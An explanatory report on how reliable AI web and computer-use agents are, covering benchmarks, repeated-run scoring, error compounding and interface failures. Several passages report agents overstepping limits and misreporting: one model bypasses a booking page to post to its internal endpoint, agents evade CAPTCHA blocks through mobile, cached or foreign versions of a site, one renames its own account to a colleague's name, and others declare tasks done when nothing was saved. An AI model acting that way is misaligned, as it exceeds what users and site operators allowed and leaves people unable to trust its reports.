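# The reliability of AI agents that operate websites: how they fail, how failures are diagnosed, and what unattended use requires

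## How an AI agent operates a website

A web agent is an AI model that operates websites through a browser to complete a task. The user gives an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent reads pages, clicks, types and scrolls until it judges the task done. Web agents belong to a wider class, computer-use agents, which also operate desktop programs such as spreadsheets and image editors. The large AI laboratories released prototypes in 2024 and 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model filled out forms and moved through web pages "often at superhuman speed", according to Fortune (2026). Reliability is harder to demonstrate than speed, because an agent may complete a task once and fail it on the next attempt, report success when the website saved nothing, or do something that nobody asked for.

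A model only takes in text and images and produces text, so it cannot operate a browser on its own. The software around it, called the harness, shows it the page, carries out its actions and limits how many steps it may take.

### The loop

*Computer use is far from solved* (2026), an essay by Steelman Labs, which builds computer-use models, describes how existing agents work. The harness captures a screenshot and a text version of what is on the screen. The model reasons over both and outputs a tool call, a structured command such as a click on the "Submit" button. The harness executes the command, and the cycle repeats.

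Computer Agent Arena, a research platform on which people watch two anonymous agents attempt the same task, uses a harness of this kind (Wang, Wang and colleagues, *Computer Agent Arena*, 2026). At each step, the model receives a 1280-by-720-pixel screenshot and responds with one function call, such as moving the mouse, clicking, typing or scrolling. It can also output DONE to end the run as finished, FAIL to give up, or CALL_USER to ask the person for help. The harness limits the number of steps and the time allowed for each response.

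Suppose a customer of an online shop tells an agent, "Return the blue kettle from order 4417 and refund my card." The harness opens the customer's order history, captures the page and sends it to the model with the instruction and a record of any earlier steps. The model writes a few sentences of reasoning and then picks an action. It has to match the intention "start a return for the kettle" to the right element or position on the page, which researchers call grounding. The browser performs the click, the shop's server sends a new page, and the harness captures that page too.

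The full record of a run is its trace. An invented trace of the kettle return might look like this:

| Step | Observation | Written reasoning | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order 4417 lists a blue kettle and a toaster, each with a "Return" link | "Two items in this order. Only the kettle goes back." | Click "Return" beside the kettle | A return form opens |
| 2 | The form has an empty "Reason" menu; under "Refund to", "Store credit" is preselected | "A reason is required. 'No longer needed' seems neutral." | Choose "No longer needed" | The menu shows the choice |
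| 3 | Same form, "Store credit" still selected | "The refund should go to the card." | Click "Original payment card" | The selection changes |
| 4 | Completed form | "Everything is filled in." | Click "Submit return" | A page appears: "Return requested, no. R-208" |
| 5 | Confirmation page | "There is a return number, so the task is complete." | DONE, with the message "Your kettle return is booked and the refund will go to your card" | The run ends |

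Each row is one step. The observation is what the harness gave the model, the action is the command the model returned, and the result is the state of the page afterwards, which becomes the next observation. The harness records all three, but the model writes the reasoning and the closing message, which may be wrong. OSU NLP, the Ohio State University group behind the web-agent test Online-Mind2Web, asks people who submit runs for automatic judging to include only factual actions, not anything the agent wrote.

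Even this small example can go wrong in several places. In step 2 the model made up a reason for the return that the customer hadn't given. In a shop that charges postage for unwanted goods but not for faulty ones, that guess costs money. The model could have used CALL_USER to ask instead. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026), a harder test, found that the agents of mid-2026 also tended to guess rather than ask the user. Step 3 matters even more. If the model had skipped it, every later click would still have worked and the confirmation page would still have appeared, but the money would have gone to store credit.

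Step 5 relies entirely on the model's judgement, because nothing in the basic loop checks whether DONE is true. The page displays the return number, but the customer cares about the backend state, meaning what the shop's server has stored. The two usually agree. When they don't, and the agent still reports the task as finished, the run is a false success.

### Page text and screenshots

The harness can show the model a page in two main ways, and many harnesses combine them.

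One way to present a page to the model is to extract text from the page's structure. A browser turns the page's code into a tree of elements, such as headings, links, fields and buttons, called the Document Object Model (DOM). The browser also derives a smaller tree from the DOM, the accessibility tree, for screen readers and similar aids. It keeps mainly each element's role, name and state, such as a button named "Submit return" or a checkbox that is ticked. The harness typically numbers each element, so that when the model outputs "click 27", the click goes to exactly that element. Grounding is easy in this form, and long text reaches the model without misread letters.

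The text version of a web page contains little information about layout, colour or size, and none about what a photograph or drawn chart depicts. The accessibility tree may list an element that a pop-up covers on the screen. If an order page has "Return" links for a kettle and a toaster, and the shop's programmers gave both links the same name and did not connect them to their products, the tree may list two identical links. Only their position on the page would then show which product each one belongs to. The full DOM of a commercial page is also very long, so harnesses trim it, which can remove information the agent needs.

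A screenshot has roughly the opposite strengths. It shows what a person would see, including the pop-up, the greyed-out button and the picture of the kettle. It doesn't show anything below the visible part of the page, the options inside a closed menu or the address behind a link, and some text may be too small to read at the given resolution. The model must also give coordinates for each click, and a click a few pixels off can hit the neighbouring control.

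Both forms are snapshots, so they miss a message that appears for two seconds between captures. They also don't include the backend state. Steelman Labs argues in an essay that agents built on this loop miss all information about timing and cannot react when a page changes. It cites WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that require an ordinary user's reaction time and motor control. People complete over 95% of the tasks, and models complete far fewer.

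Harnesses increasingly offer a third way to operate a website by letting the model write code. Browser Use, which sells a web agent, credits its largest improvement to a harness that could run Python to parse a page's code, where earlier it had only offered tools such as clicking and typing. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) likewise combines clicking, typing and dragging with commands that run directly on the operating system. Models given such tools may stop using the page. Steelman Labs describes a hotel-booking task in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 read the site's source code, found the internal address to which the booking page sends its data, and posted the reservation there directly. Steelman Labs sells an alternative approach and has an interest in calling this a flaw, and one could also call it efficient. Its warning about side effects is still reasonable, because an agent that bypasses the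 page can miss the notices and confirmation prompts a shop puts there.

### Capability and reliability

An agent is capable of handling the kettle return if it can complete it at all, and reliable if it does so every time without also returning the toaster. One successful run shows capability, but measuring reliability takes many runs of the same task. Researchers distinguish the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds (pass@k) from the chance that all *k* do (pass^k).

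Most published scores give the share of tasks in a test that an agent completed, usually with one attempt at each. An agent that scores 85% might always fail the same 15% of tasks, or it might fail any task about one time in seven, and the score doesn't show which. A business could use the first kind of agent by not giving it the tasks it fails, but it couldn't know which of the second kind's runs to distrust.

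Developers also differ in which runs they count. Steel.dev, which keeps public tables of agent results and the conditions of each run, notes that Anthropic's score for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 is an average over five runs, while Google's for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three. An average is closer to what a user should expect, while the best of several runs is more a measure of capability. A completion score can also miss the "nothing else" half of reliability entirely. OSWorld 2.0 has a safety audit with eight checks on each run, but it reports the results separately, so an agent can get full marks for a task while failing the audit.

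### Where agents stand in late 2026

The best reported scores on short tasks are now high. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, covering shopping, travel, finance and government services. When Xue, Qi and colleagues introduced it in 2025, agents with strong reported results on WebVoyager, an older test, scored much lower on the new one, and many did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* now lists Browser Use's commercial agent at 97.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 93.0%.

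Steel.dev warns on its *Online-Mind2Web* page that scores can depend heavily on whether the runs are judged by people, the benchmark's own automatic judge or one that the vendor built. On Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents itself, the plain *SeeAct* harness with GPT-5 (August 2025) completed only 42.33% of the tasks. The model, harness and judge all differ between this result and the 97% result, so the gap cannot be attributed to better models alone.

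Results are similar on OSWorld, which tests general computer use with 369 desktop tasks involving files, spreadsheets, settings and creative programs. gentic.news gives a human score of 72.4% on the corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. In June, R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4%, Claude Fable 5 at 85.0% and GPT-5.5 at 78.7%. The Hangzhou reporter 赵 (2026) wrote that an agent from a company in China's Zhejiang province took first place in August with 90.2%.

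*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) split more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used AI judges, aligned with human annotations, to decide whether agents had met each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The two percentages count different things, but the lower one suggests that an agent can reach a good final result while missing some subgoals along the way.

Agents fall short on long tasks. The OSWorld 2.0 benchmark has 108 of these, such as filing an expense claim or filling in a student visa form, and it hosts 31 websites itself. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Yuan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the original OSWorld. Graders assess each task at about 27 checkpoints, which produce two scores. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, full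 completion counts only tasks in which every checkpoint passes, while the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints passed.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best full-completion rate on *OSWorld 2.0*, at 20.6%. Newer models have since scored much higher. In early December, Claude Opus 5 led the benchmark's leaderboard with 44.33%, according to Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark and maintains the leaderboard.

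| Agent | Tasks completed in full | Partial score | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% | 77.67% | Snorkel AI, top entry |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, via Steel.dev; modified tasks and grading |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 39.25% | 69.56% | Snorkel AI; Meta's own figure is 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.43% | 68.31% | Snorkel AI, a second entry |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 27.34% | 62.72% | Snorkel AI |
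| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's authors |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI, via Steel.dev; offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2% | Google, via Steel.dev; offline tasks only, best of three runs |

The order of the rows is not very reliable. Snorkel AI's board lists Claude Opus 5 twice with the same stated effort and tool setting, but the two results are almost 13 points apart. Steel.dev also notes that the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in tasks and grading. The rise since the summer is still real, because even the lower Opus 5 result is well above 20.6%, and Anthropic's own comparison table gives Opus 5 a partial score of 70.6%, compared with 55.7% for Opus 4.8.

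The harness also affects how many tasks an agent completes. Letting Opus 4.8 send several actions at once raised its full completion rate from 18.52% to 20.6%. Raising the step limit from 150 to 300 and then 500 took Claude Opus 4.7 from 4.6% to 13% and then 13.9%, but GPT-5.5 stayed at 13% at all three limits. Agents have also become faster. OpenAI estimated from a simulation of running time that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

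The partial scores can mislead anyone thinking of leaving an agent to do a task unsupervised. An expense claim with 21 of 27 checkpoints correct scores 78%, but the finance department may still send it back, or it may pay the wrong amount. For work that nobody reviews, the full completion rate is more relevant, and on tasks of this length it was still below 50%.

Snorkel AI's leaderboard had no OSWorld 2.0 entry for the newest flagship models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better computer use. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 47.5% of tasks and Fable 5.2 passed 46.9% on Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional work, in which agents operate real software through its graphical interface and typed commands. The best result Steelman Labs could cite in July was 26.2%, but the test has since moved to version 1.1, so the newer scores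 may not be strictly comparable with that one.

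## Measuring whether an agent succeeds every time

To measure how reliably an agent handles the kettle return, a tester has to reset the shop to the same starting state and give the agent the same instruction again, preferably many times. Researchers usually summarise these runs with pass@k (at least one of k runs succeeds) or pass^k (all k succeed), and the two scores can differ widely for the same agent.

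### Two scores for repeated runs

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on models that write code. The metric suits coding because a programmer can generate ten versions of a function, test them and keep one that runs. The paper traces pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents that change bookings and issue refunds. These agents have to get every refund right, because a wrong one can't be discarded like a failed version of a function.

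If an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task on each run, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs and a 33% chance of succeeding every time.

In practice the true chance is unknown, so testers estimate it. They run each task n times and count the successes, c. For any k up to n, the estimate is

pass^k = the average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of groups of k runs that can be chosen from n, and C(c, k) is the number of those groups that contain only successes. The fraction is therefore the share of groups in which every run succeeded. The matching estimate for pass@k is one minus the share of groups with no successes, or 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

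Suppose a tester runs three tasks five times each:

| Task | Successes in 5 runs | pass^1 | pass^3 | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return a kettle | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change a delivery date | 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Redeem a gift card | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The agent completed the delivery-date task in three of five runs. There are ten ways to pick three of those runs, and only one consists of the three successes, so the task's pass^3 is 0.1. The ordinary average score is pass^1, and pass^5 is the share of tasks that the agent completed in all five runs.

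Pass^k has to be measured with repeated runs. Raising the average score to the power of k gives too low a figure because it treats every task as equally hard. In this example, 0.53 to the fifth power is 0.04, but the agent completed a third of the tasks all five times. In three runs of each OSWorld task, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured an average score of 57.6% for GPT-5 and a pass^3 of 45.4%, while cubing the average gives 19%.

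A perfect record over a few runs is also weaker evidence than it looks. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run of a task will still succeed in five out of five runs 59% of the time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses another score, outcome consistency. For a task with success rate p, it is (2p − 1)², so it equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The three tasks above would average 0.68. The gift card task scores 1 because the agent always fails it, and an operator can at least avoid giving the agent such a task. But outcome consistency is not useful on its own, because an agent that never completes anything also scores 1.

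### How much results change from run to run

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task, using a harness called Agent S3. The agent completed about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% all ten times. On roughly four tasks in ten, then, the agent could succeed but didn't do so every time.

Best-case scores can also hide differences between models. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks. The agents sent structured requests directly to a simulated server instead of reading and clicking web pages. The models' scores were within seven percentage points of each other when one success in five runs was enough, but the spread grew to 44 points when all five runs had to succeed.

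Results on web pages are similarly unstable. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built *ComponentBench*, a set of 2,910 short tasks, each centred on one kind of page element, such as a date picker or a slider, and ran several models twice on 278 of them. GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots alone, scored 52.5% both times, but the result changed on 17.3% of the tasks. That works out at 146 tasks passed in each run but only 122 in both, a pass^2 of 44%. Results changed less often for stronger set-ups. Gemini 3 Flash in the Browser Use harness had the same result on 97.5% of tasks. The changes were concentrated in the medium and hard tasks and in those that involved dragging or sliders.

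Scores on longer web tasks can vary more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which uses real business web applications, a Qwen model earned 0.80 of the available credit on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model got 0.10 twice and then 0.70.

Three runs per task are enough to reveal much of this inconsistency. In *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), agents scored zero in at least one run and above zero in another on 11.8% to 20.4% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, depending on the model. The figure was 12.4% for GPT-5 and 12.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

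Most of these models have since been replaced. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested the consistency of newer models, though not on web tasks. They used professional tasks from Agents' Last Exam and command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. They ran five models five times on each of 50 Agents' Last Exam tasks and graded every run as pass, partial or fail. GPT-5.6 Sol's grade varied between runs on 18% of tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's varied on 46%. In a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time.

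On Terminal-Bench, the first of each model's five runs at a task was taken as the recorded score, as on a leaderboard with one attempt per task. The five models together had 180 recorded passes, and in 68 of these cases the model failed the same task in at least one of its other four runs. This happened for 21 of Claude Fable 5.1's 43 passes and 13 of Claude Opus 5.5's 47. The runs came from public leaderboard submissions with different harnesses and settings, so they are a poor basis for ranking the models, but they show that recent models still pass many tasks only some of the time.

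Testing an agent once on each task overstates its reliability on the tasks it passes, because it passes some of them by luck. An operator who automates every task that worked once should expect some of them to fail later.

To track reliability over time, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require web browsing and file handling. Their overall reliability score, which also covers properties such as sensitivity to rephrased instructions, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Outcome consistency stayed low throughout. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to do a task and doesn't always use the same one.

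The variation also makes small improvements hard to detect. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on programming tasks and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. A two-point gain after a developer changes an agent's instructions may therefore be noise. Repeating runs helps, but slowly. In *GUI-HARVEST*, going from one run per task to three cut the standard error of one model's average from 1.61 points to 0.93. Measures of instability also vary. When Sediqin and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 in two rounds with the same configuration, 25.3% of tasks changed category in one round and 46.0% in the other, a gap far larger than the different choice of tasks would explain.

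### Why the same agent fails the second time

An agent's results may vary between runs because the model's output is partly random. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the model picks the most probable option. Its output can still vary because computers round the numbers they add, so the order of the additions slightly affects the sum. That order can depend on how many other requests a busy server is processing. Rabanser and colleagues used temperature zero wherever the model allowed it and still saw outcomes change between runs.

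Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed both sources of chance by setting the temperature to zero and using software that makes the arithmetic independent of other requests. This required models that they could run themselves, so they tested three fairly small ones, with three runs per task. In a second test, they also had the model write a plan once and follow it in every run.

| Model | pass^3, normal sampling | pass^3, no sampling randomness | pass^3, fixed plan as well |
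|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |

Removing the randomness helped OpenCUA and UI-TARS and hurt Qwen. To test whether these effects were due to chance, the researchers counted how many tasks became reliable, meaning three successes out of three, and how many stopped being reliable. OpenCUA gained a net 20 tasks, UI-TARS gained 19 and Qwen lost 20, all statistically significant changes. Qwen may have done worse because a model without randomness repeats its mistakes as well as its successes. Fixing the plan undid most of Qwen's loss, but it added little for OpenCUA and removed much of UI-TARS's gain.

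All three models still scored lower on pass^3 than on a single run with the randomness removed, so something outside the model must have differed between the runs. *GUI-HARVEST* lists the likely causes. Even after a clean reset, two screenshots taken a minute apart differ in the clock and the blinking cursor, and during a run, pages load at different speeds and notifications appear. Each screenshot feeds into the model's next decision, so a tiny difference can change the rest of the run. In one pair of runs, the first four steps were the same, the fifth was different, and one run passed while the other failed. Bjarnason and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text the model produced.

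To test how much such details matter, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed the desktop's wallpaper, icons, cursor size, dock position and time zone, none of which affected what the agent had to do. They compared three runs on the standard desktop with one standard run plus two on altered desktops. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 score fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, a statistically significant net loss of 20 reliable tasks. GPT-5's score fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could have been chance, and Kimi K2.5's barely moved from its already low 36%.

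Real websites change far more than this from day to day, with new banners, rearranged menus and different products on the front page. Repeating a task in a frozen test environment therefore probably overestimates how well the agent will do next month. Forcing the agent to behave identically each time would not solve that problem, and could make it worse if the agent then adapts less well to a changed page. In the same study, clearer instructions raised pass^3 for all three larger models.

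### How errors add up over a long task

Long tasks are hard partly because they contain more chances to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a task has N steps that must all be right, then in the simplest model its chance of success is p^N. An agent that is right 99% of the time per step would complete a 10-step task 90% of the time and a 50-step task about 61% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls on OSWorld 2.0. Over that many steps, an agent with 99% accuracy per step would succeed in about 4% of runs, and it would need 99.8% accuracy per step to succeed in half of them.

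The same arithmetic applies to larger units. Guan and colleagues point out that a task with five critical interactions, each 80% reliable, would succeed about 33% of the time.

This calculation makes two assumptions that rarely hold: that any error causes the whole task to fail, and that errors at different steps are independent.

Agents notice and fix some of their mistakes. If the agent in the 50-step task makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects four out of five of those errors before they affect the result, its chance of success rises from 61% to about 90%. Many errors on a website are easy to undo. A wrong menu choice takes one more click to fix, as long as the agent notices it before pressing "Submit". But recovery uses up steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, and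 a harness with a step limit may stop the run before the agent finishes.

The second assumption can be wrong in either direction. One mistake often leads to another because the agent bases its next decisions on a false belief. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to use the company chat to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. The run was lost once the message had gone to the wrong person and the agent believed otherwise, so multiplying an average error rate across those 81 turns would make no sense. Error rates may also climb as the record of earlier steps gets longer. If the agent is right 99% of the time for the first 25 steps and 97% for the next 25, its chance of getting all 50 steps right is 36%, whereas a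 tester who had measured only short tasks would have predicted 61%.

If the average error rate over whole runs stays the same, though, clustered errors leave more runs untouched. Suppose 100 runs of 50 steps contain 50 errors, a rate of 1% per step. Errors scattered at random would spoil about 39 runs. Errors in bunches of five would spoil only ten, although those ten would go badly wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption that the evidence has not confirmed. Instead, runs tend either to go fine or to fail completely, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

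Wan and colleagues tested the multiplication directly by joining up to 20 subtasks into chains and comparing the pass rate on the longest chains with the product of the pass rates on the separate subtasks. The agents' pass rate was 33 percentage points higher than the product predicted. Some of this gap comes from the test's design. The grader checks only the final result and the earlier results it depends on, and a typical successful run on a 20-subtask chain needed just 14 requests, so the agents weren't really completing 20 separate jobs in a row. The average pass rate still fell from 93% on single subtasks to 74% on the 20-subtask chains, even after the researchers excluded the chains that no model could pass.

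Errors can also be correlated between runs, which limits how much retrying helps. If failures were independent, an agent with a 60% success rate would fail three times in a row only 6% of the time. But in *PreAct* (2026), four tasks on phones and desktops failed in all five runs with both Claude and Gemini. The causes were in the interface, such as a drawing area missing from the accessibility tree or a slider that didn't respond to scrolling, so another attempt would have hit the same obstacle. Errors can also be correlated across many agents working on the same website. With a 1% error rate, agents processing returns might make ten scattered errors per thousand, or none for months and then a thousand wrong refunds in one night after the shop redesigns its return form.

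## Mistakes in reading the page, operating it and following the task

To return the kettle, an agent has to find the right "Return" link, fill in the form, get past anything that covers or blocks the page, and remember that the refund should go to the card. Agents make mistakes at every step. Researchers have counted these mistakes by reading the traces of failed runs or by using software to label the traces. Their counts differ considerably, often for reasons that have little to do with the agents.

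### Choosing the wrong element

Grounding errors, in which the model has the right intention but acts on the wrong part of the page, are more likely where several controls look alike. One test page built by Guan and colleagues has three small tables, Orders, Invoices and Payouts, each with its own filters and "Apply" button. The agent has to filter only the Invoices table, for late payments in euros, and click that table's button. If it sets the same filters in the Orders table instead, every click works but the task fails.

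Small errors in position matter too. GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots, had to drag the role "Editor" from a list of available roles to a list of assigned ones. It aimed one row too high and dragged "Admin" instead. It later moved "Editor" too but never removed "Admin", and on a real website this would have given someone administrator rights.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, read 100 failed runs by hand and attributed 13 to grounding and interaction errors, such as clicking a neighbouring element or missing a small drop-down. The runs came from several training versions of a small model (about 4 billion parameters) on the live websites of Online-Mind2Web. Guan and colleagues found a similar share, 11.2%, when they used automatic rules to label 8,864 failed runs by five models. But when GPT-5.4 labelled the 2,752 failures of one of those models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it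 put 31.6% in this category. Part of the difference comes from the labels, since those GPT-5.4 used had no separate categories for sliders and dragging, so it had to put those failures in other categories.

How often an agent picks the wrong element also depends on how the harness presents the page. Guan and colleagues gave six models the same ComponentBench tasks in four ways. Three used an otherwise identical harness that gave the model a screenshot with the accessibility tree, a screenshot with numbered marks drawn over the controls, or a plain screenshot on which it had to give coordinates. The fourth used the Browser Use harness, which adds tools for working with the page's structure and allows up to four actions per step, so its agents could take up to 80 actions, compared with 20 for the others.

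| Model | Screenshot only | Screenshot with numbered marks | Screenshot and accessibility tree | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 87.1% | 89.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.1% | 74.7% | 79.1% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 73.5% | 77.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.5% | 54.4% | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9% | 78.5% | 83.1% | 87.0% |

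GPT-5 mini lost 34 points when it had to work from the screenshot alone, while GPT-5.4 did slightly better with only the screenshot than with the accessibility tree, a text version of the page. The tree seems to make up for weak visual grounding, and it helps less once a model can locate things by sight.

This only holds on uncluttered pages. A medium amount of clutter around the control lowered agents' scores by an average of 14.3 points when they worked from screenshots alone, but by only 0.2 points when they also had the accessibility tree. GPT-5.4 did better from screenshots alone on pages without clutter (86.1%, against 81.6% with the tree), but better with the tree on pages with medium clutter (82.3%, against 72.6% from screenshots alone). A developer who chooses a harness by testing it on uncluttered pages could therefore choose the wrong one for a cluttered online shop.

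### Date pickers, sliders and other difficult controls

Once the agent has found the right control, it still has to operate it. Guan and colleagues' tasks are easy for people, who needed an average of 2.7 actions and 4.8 seconds. The following controls were among the hardest for agents. The pass rates are averages over the six models and four ways of presenting the page.

| Control | Agents' pass rate | Actions a person needed |
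|---|---|---|
| Table columns with adjustable widths | 24.4% | 1.7 |
| Movable divider between two panes | 38.3% | 1.3 |
| Slider with two handles, such as a price range | 39.9% | 1.9 |
| Rich text editor | 40.7% | 4.9 |
| Picker for a range of dates and times | 48.9% | 10.5 |
| Board with cards to drag between columns | 52.1% | 1.4 |
| The browser's standard drop-down menu | 53.1% | 1.4 |
| Feed that loads more items as the user scrolls | 53.3% | 4.3 |

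The date picker is laborious for people too, but most of the other controls take a single mouse movement. It is surprising that the standard drop-down causes trouble. One likely reason is that the browser draws the open list separately from the page, so a screenshot may not include it.

The most common problem in the failed runs, at 20.2%, was setting a value on a continuous scale. For example, GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a server's load meter to 42%. It found the right meter at once, but the bar was only about 100 pixels wide, so each pixel was worth about one percentage point. The agent moved the meter from 15% to about 28% in smaller and smaller nudges, then ran out of steps. It had understood the task, so more reasoning would probably not have helped.

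In another 19.9% of failures, the agent opened a menu, started editing a field or selected some text, and then lost that state before it could use it. In 11.6% it never confirmed its choice, which is like filling in the return form and not clicking "Submit return". In 9.6% it didn't know the procedure the control required. For example, agents found the correct row in an editable table but couldn't get the cell into editing mode.

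These percentages are rough. The automatic rules first assign a likely category based on the type of control, so a slider failure counts as a problem with setting the value unless the trace shows another cause. The researchers also wrote detailed accounts of 20 failures and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to try to refute them. The model changed the category of five.

Giving the agent access to the page's structure helps with some controls and hurts with others. On text and code editors, agents in the Browser Use harness passed 83.6% of tasks, compared with 46.4% from screenshots alone. On tasks that involved dragging, they passed 29.7%, compared with 57.4% from screenshots and 72.1% with the accessibility tree. Commands that act on elements in the page's code can't reproduce a real drag, so a harness that works well for filling in forms may work poorly for moving cards on a project board.

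Guan and colleagues also built a harder set of 912 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best screenshot-only result, passing 65.4% of the tasks. That may be an underestimate, because the researchers used their own harness rather than Anthropic's, and the screenshots didn't show the mouse cursor. The models of late 2026 probably do better, but a model that can plan a two-hour task may still be unable to operate a price slider.

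### Repeated clicks and other loops

When a click has no effect, the next screenshot looks the same as the last, and the model may well repeat the click. In *BrowserForge*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) sorted 100 runs of a small model they had trained to operate websites from screenshots. Like the model in *OpenWebRL*, it had about 4 billion parameters and worked on the live sites of Online-Mind2Web.

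| How the run went | Runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Clicked the same spot at least four times with no change | 29 |
| Used the back button at least three times | 22 |
| Ended with at least five scrolls in a row | 20 |
| Ended cleanly with a finish action or an answer | 11 |
| Mentioned a CAPTCHA or another access block | 9 |
| Reached the 30-step limit without any of these patterns | 8 |
| Took no action | 1 |

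The 11 clean endings are not a success rate. An automatic judge scored the same model at 33.33% on the full benchmark, so either the sample was unusually poor or some runs in the other rows completed their tasks. For example, a shopper who returns to the results page three times is often comparing products.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the agent lacks feedback more than skill, because it doesn't notice that its click did nothing. There is good evidence that feedback helps. Yang and colleagues use a harness that compares the page before and after each action and sends the model a short message about the difference, such as that a click opened no new page, that a field contains different text from what the agent typed, or that the page cannot scroll any further. When they trained the same model without these messages, its success rate fell from 65.0% to 57.0% on Online-Mind2Web and from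 63.3% to 56.7% on DeepShop, a set of shopping tasks. Adding the messages to an agent that wasn't trained to use them might help less.

Feedback can't fix every loop, because the repetition often results from another problem. Guan and colleagues found that 55.8% of failed runs ended in a repeated action, with a share between about 48% and 67% for every kind of underlying problem. In one case, GPT-5.4 mini had to put the cards on a project board in the order shown in a reference panel. It misread the panel as matching the board and spent all 20 steps declaring the task complete without moving a card. A rule against repetition would have ended this run sooner but not corrected the misreading.

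### Pop-ups, CAPTCHAs and unreachable pages

Sometimes the website stops an agent that has done nothing wrong. Of the 100 failures that Yang and colleagues read, 51 were due to pages that didn't load, sites that refused access, or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. In most of these runs the agent had been following a reasonable plan. The failures came from runs without the paid browser service that the researchers used for their official scores. That service solves CAPTCHAs and keeps browser sessions stable, so an operator with a similar one would see fewer of these failures.

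*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) examines how different models react to such obstacles. The researchers asked people to submit web tasks, watch two agents attempt each one and comment on individual steps. Complaints about CAPTCHAs and similar checks appeared in about 7% of the 218 sets of comments. The researchers then tested five models from early 2025 on larger sets of tasks built around the obstacles, running every model in the Browser Use harness.

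A test of how agents respond to CAPTCHAs used 220 tasks on the travel site Expedia, which reliably blocked the agents. OpenAI's o4-mini tried the widest range of ways around the block. It looked for the mobile version of the site in 59% of tasks, for a cached copy in 45% and for another country's version of Expedia in 29%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never tried any of these. It moved to a different website in 60% of tasks, which o4-mini did in 5%.

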